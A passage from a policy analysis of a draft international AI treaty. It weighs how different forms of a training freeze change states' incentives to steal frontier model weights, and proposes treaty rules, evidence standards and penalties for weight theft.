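A six-month freeze raises the payoff from theft much less than a two-year freeze does (2.7 times compared with 7.9 times), but it leaves little time to improve security. Scher and colleagues think even five years might not be enough to learn how to control superintelligence, so a freeze long enough for that may also greatly raise the payoff from theft.

Making the freeze renewable would reduce the incentive to steal a little, since a thief responds to how long it expects the freeze to last. A freeze that is certain to last four years multiplies the payoff from theft by nearly 15, while a two-year freeze with an even chance of renewal for another two multiplies the expected payoff by about 11. But uncertainty about renewal would encourage every country to stay ready to resume training.

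Pacing training at half speed only doubles the payoff from theft, and the stolen model still falls behind. But developers keep producing more capable models, each a new target. Pacing might work best as a temporary measure while companies improve their security before a freeze. A cap that left research free would also let permitted models eventually overtake a stolen one, but because those models would keep improving, the cap would fail to hold AI at a safe level.

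The treaty could instead let parties that are behind train models, under supervision, that are as good as the best existing ones but no better. If China closed the gap in seven months, a theft would be worth about 30 point-months, the same as in a race, however long the freeze lasted. But the leader would lose its advantage, and the draft's cap would forbid such large training runs without a special exemption. Catching up also poses a safety risk because, as Scher and colleagues point out, nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it. A run meant to match the frontier might pass it, a risk that sharing an existing model avoids.

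Whatever form the pause takes, companies should strengthen their security before governments exchange information about training runs and data centres. Appendix C would have the United States and China notify each other of major training runs and disclose the locations of data centres before the full treaty exists. These steps build trust, but they also reveal when and where a thief should look for the last model trained before the freeze.

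### Rules on theft

The draft doesn't clearly make weight theft a violation. Its nearest rule is a sentence in Article XIII about access to other parties' models, but that sentence appears in a paragraph on the technical body's own tests, so a state accused of theft could argue that it applies only to those tests. Articles XI and XII, on violations and protective action, don't mention theft. Article XII authorises sabotage or force only to prevent the development or use of superintelligence, so it wouldn't allow either against a state that merely ran a stolen model.

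The treaty should explicitly forbid parties to take, keep, run or pass on another party's closed model without permission. Banning possession would cover a copy stolen during the negotiations, before the treaty took effect. But a government already hiding a copy might refuse to sign, or sign without disclosing it.

Enforcement would then face a larger obstacle, because under the draft the Executive Council can find that a party has broken the treaty only by consensus of its members, initially the United States and China. If either stole from the other, it could block a finding against itself and veto a short-notice inspection. A separate panel on which the accused had no vote could establish the facts, but both governments might reject its authority. In that case, the treaty could at least allow the victim to take agreed, proportionate measures of its own.

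States should agree in advance on what counts as evidence of theft. Owners could deposit tests that identify their models with the technical body, which would keep them sealed until someone made an accusation. The tests would help identify stolen models offered as public services, but would be much less useful for models used privately. According to *AI Security Priorities*, the US government usually identifies who was behind a major cyber operation, but finds it harder to prove this in public without leaving the accused room to deny it. A treaty panel that could examine secret evidence might help, if intelligence services trusted it.

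The response to theft also needs preparation. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that the United States commit itself to consequences for weight theft, such as economic sanctions, and keep the details in a classified plan. This should make the threat more believable without forcing the government into an unsuitable response. The draft already lists some suitable penalties for violations in general, including extra monitoring, sanctions and the surrender of AI hardware.

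*AI Security Priorities* warns that publicly naming weights as a protected national asset could also draw attention to their value and vulnerability. A state that wanted to leave the treaty could use a false accusation as an excuse. Still, a rival intelligence service would almost certainly know that frontier models are valuable without a treaty, and without a rule the victim would have to work out its response during a crisis.

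| Provision | Effect on theft | Main cost | In the MIRI draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified security before an owner may run its strongest models | Lower chance of success | Customers wait for the best models | No |
| Copies at only a few sites | Lower chance of success | Less capacity, worse outages | For chips, not weights |
| Limits on data leaving groups of chips | Lower chance of success | Some services become impractical | Optional, to prevent training |
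| Checkpoints tested at the owner's site | Lower chance of success | Officials depend more on the owner | Allowed, not required |
| No treaty protection for cyber operations against systems holding weights | Higher risk of a penalty | Less warning of secret training | No |
| Sealing unreleased models | Lower chance of success | Loss of their use in research and defence | No |
| Deleting the strongest models | No payoff, unless a copy survives | Nobody can verify it, and a thief may end up ahead | No |
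| Supervised access to the leader's models | Lower payoff, and a privilege to lose | Smaller lead, wider misuse | No |
| Only registered models in declared data centres | Lower payoff, higher risk of discovery | Paperwork and loss of privacy | No |
| Lower memory limit for unmonitored clusters | Lower payoff | Many more clusters to find | Possible as a revision |
| Supervised training up to the existing frontier | Lower payoff | Smaller lead, risk of passing the frontier | Only by special exemption |
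| Ban on taking, keeping or running another party's model | Higher penalty | Disputes and false accusations | Unclear |
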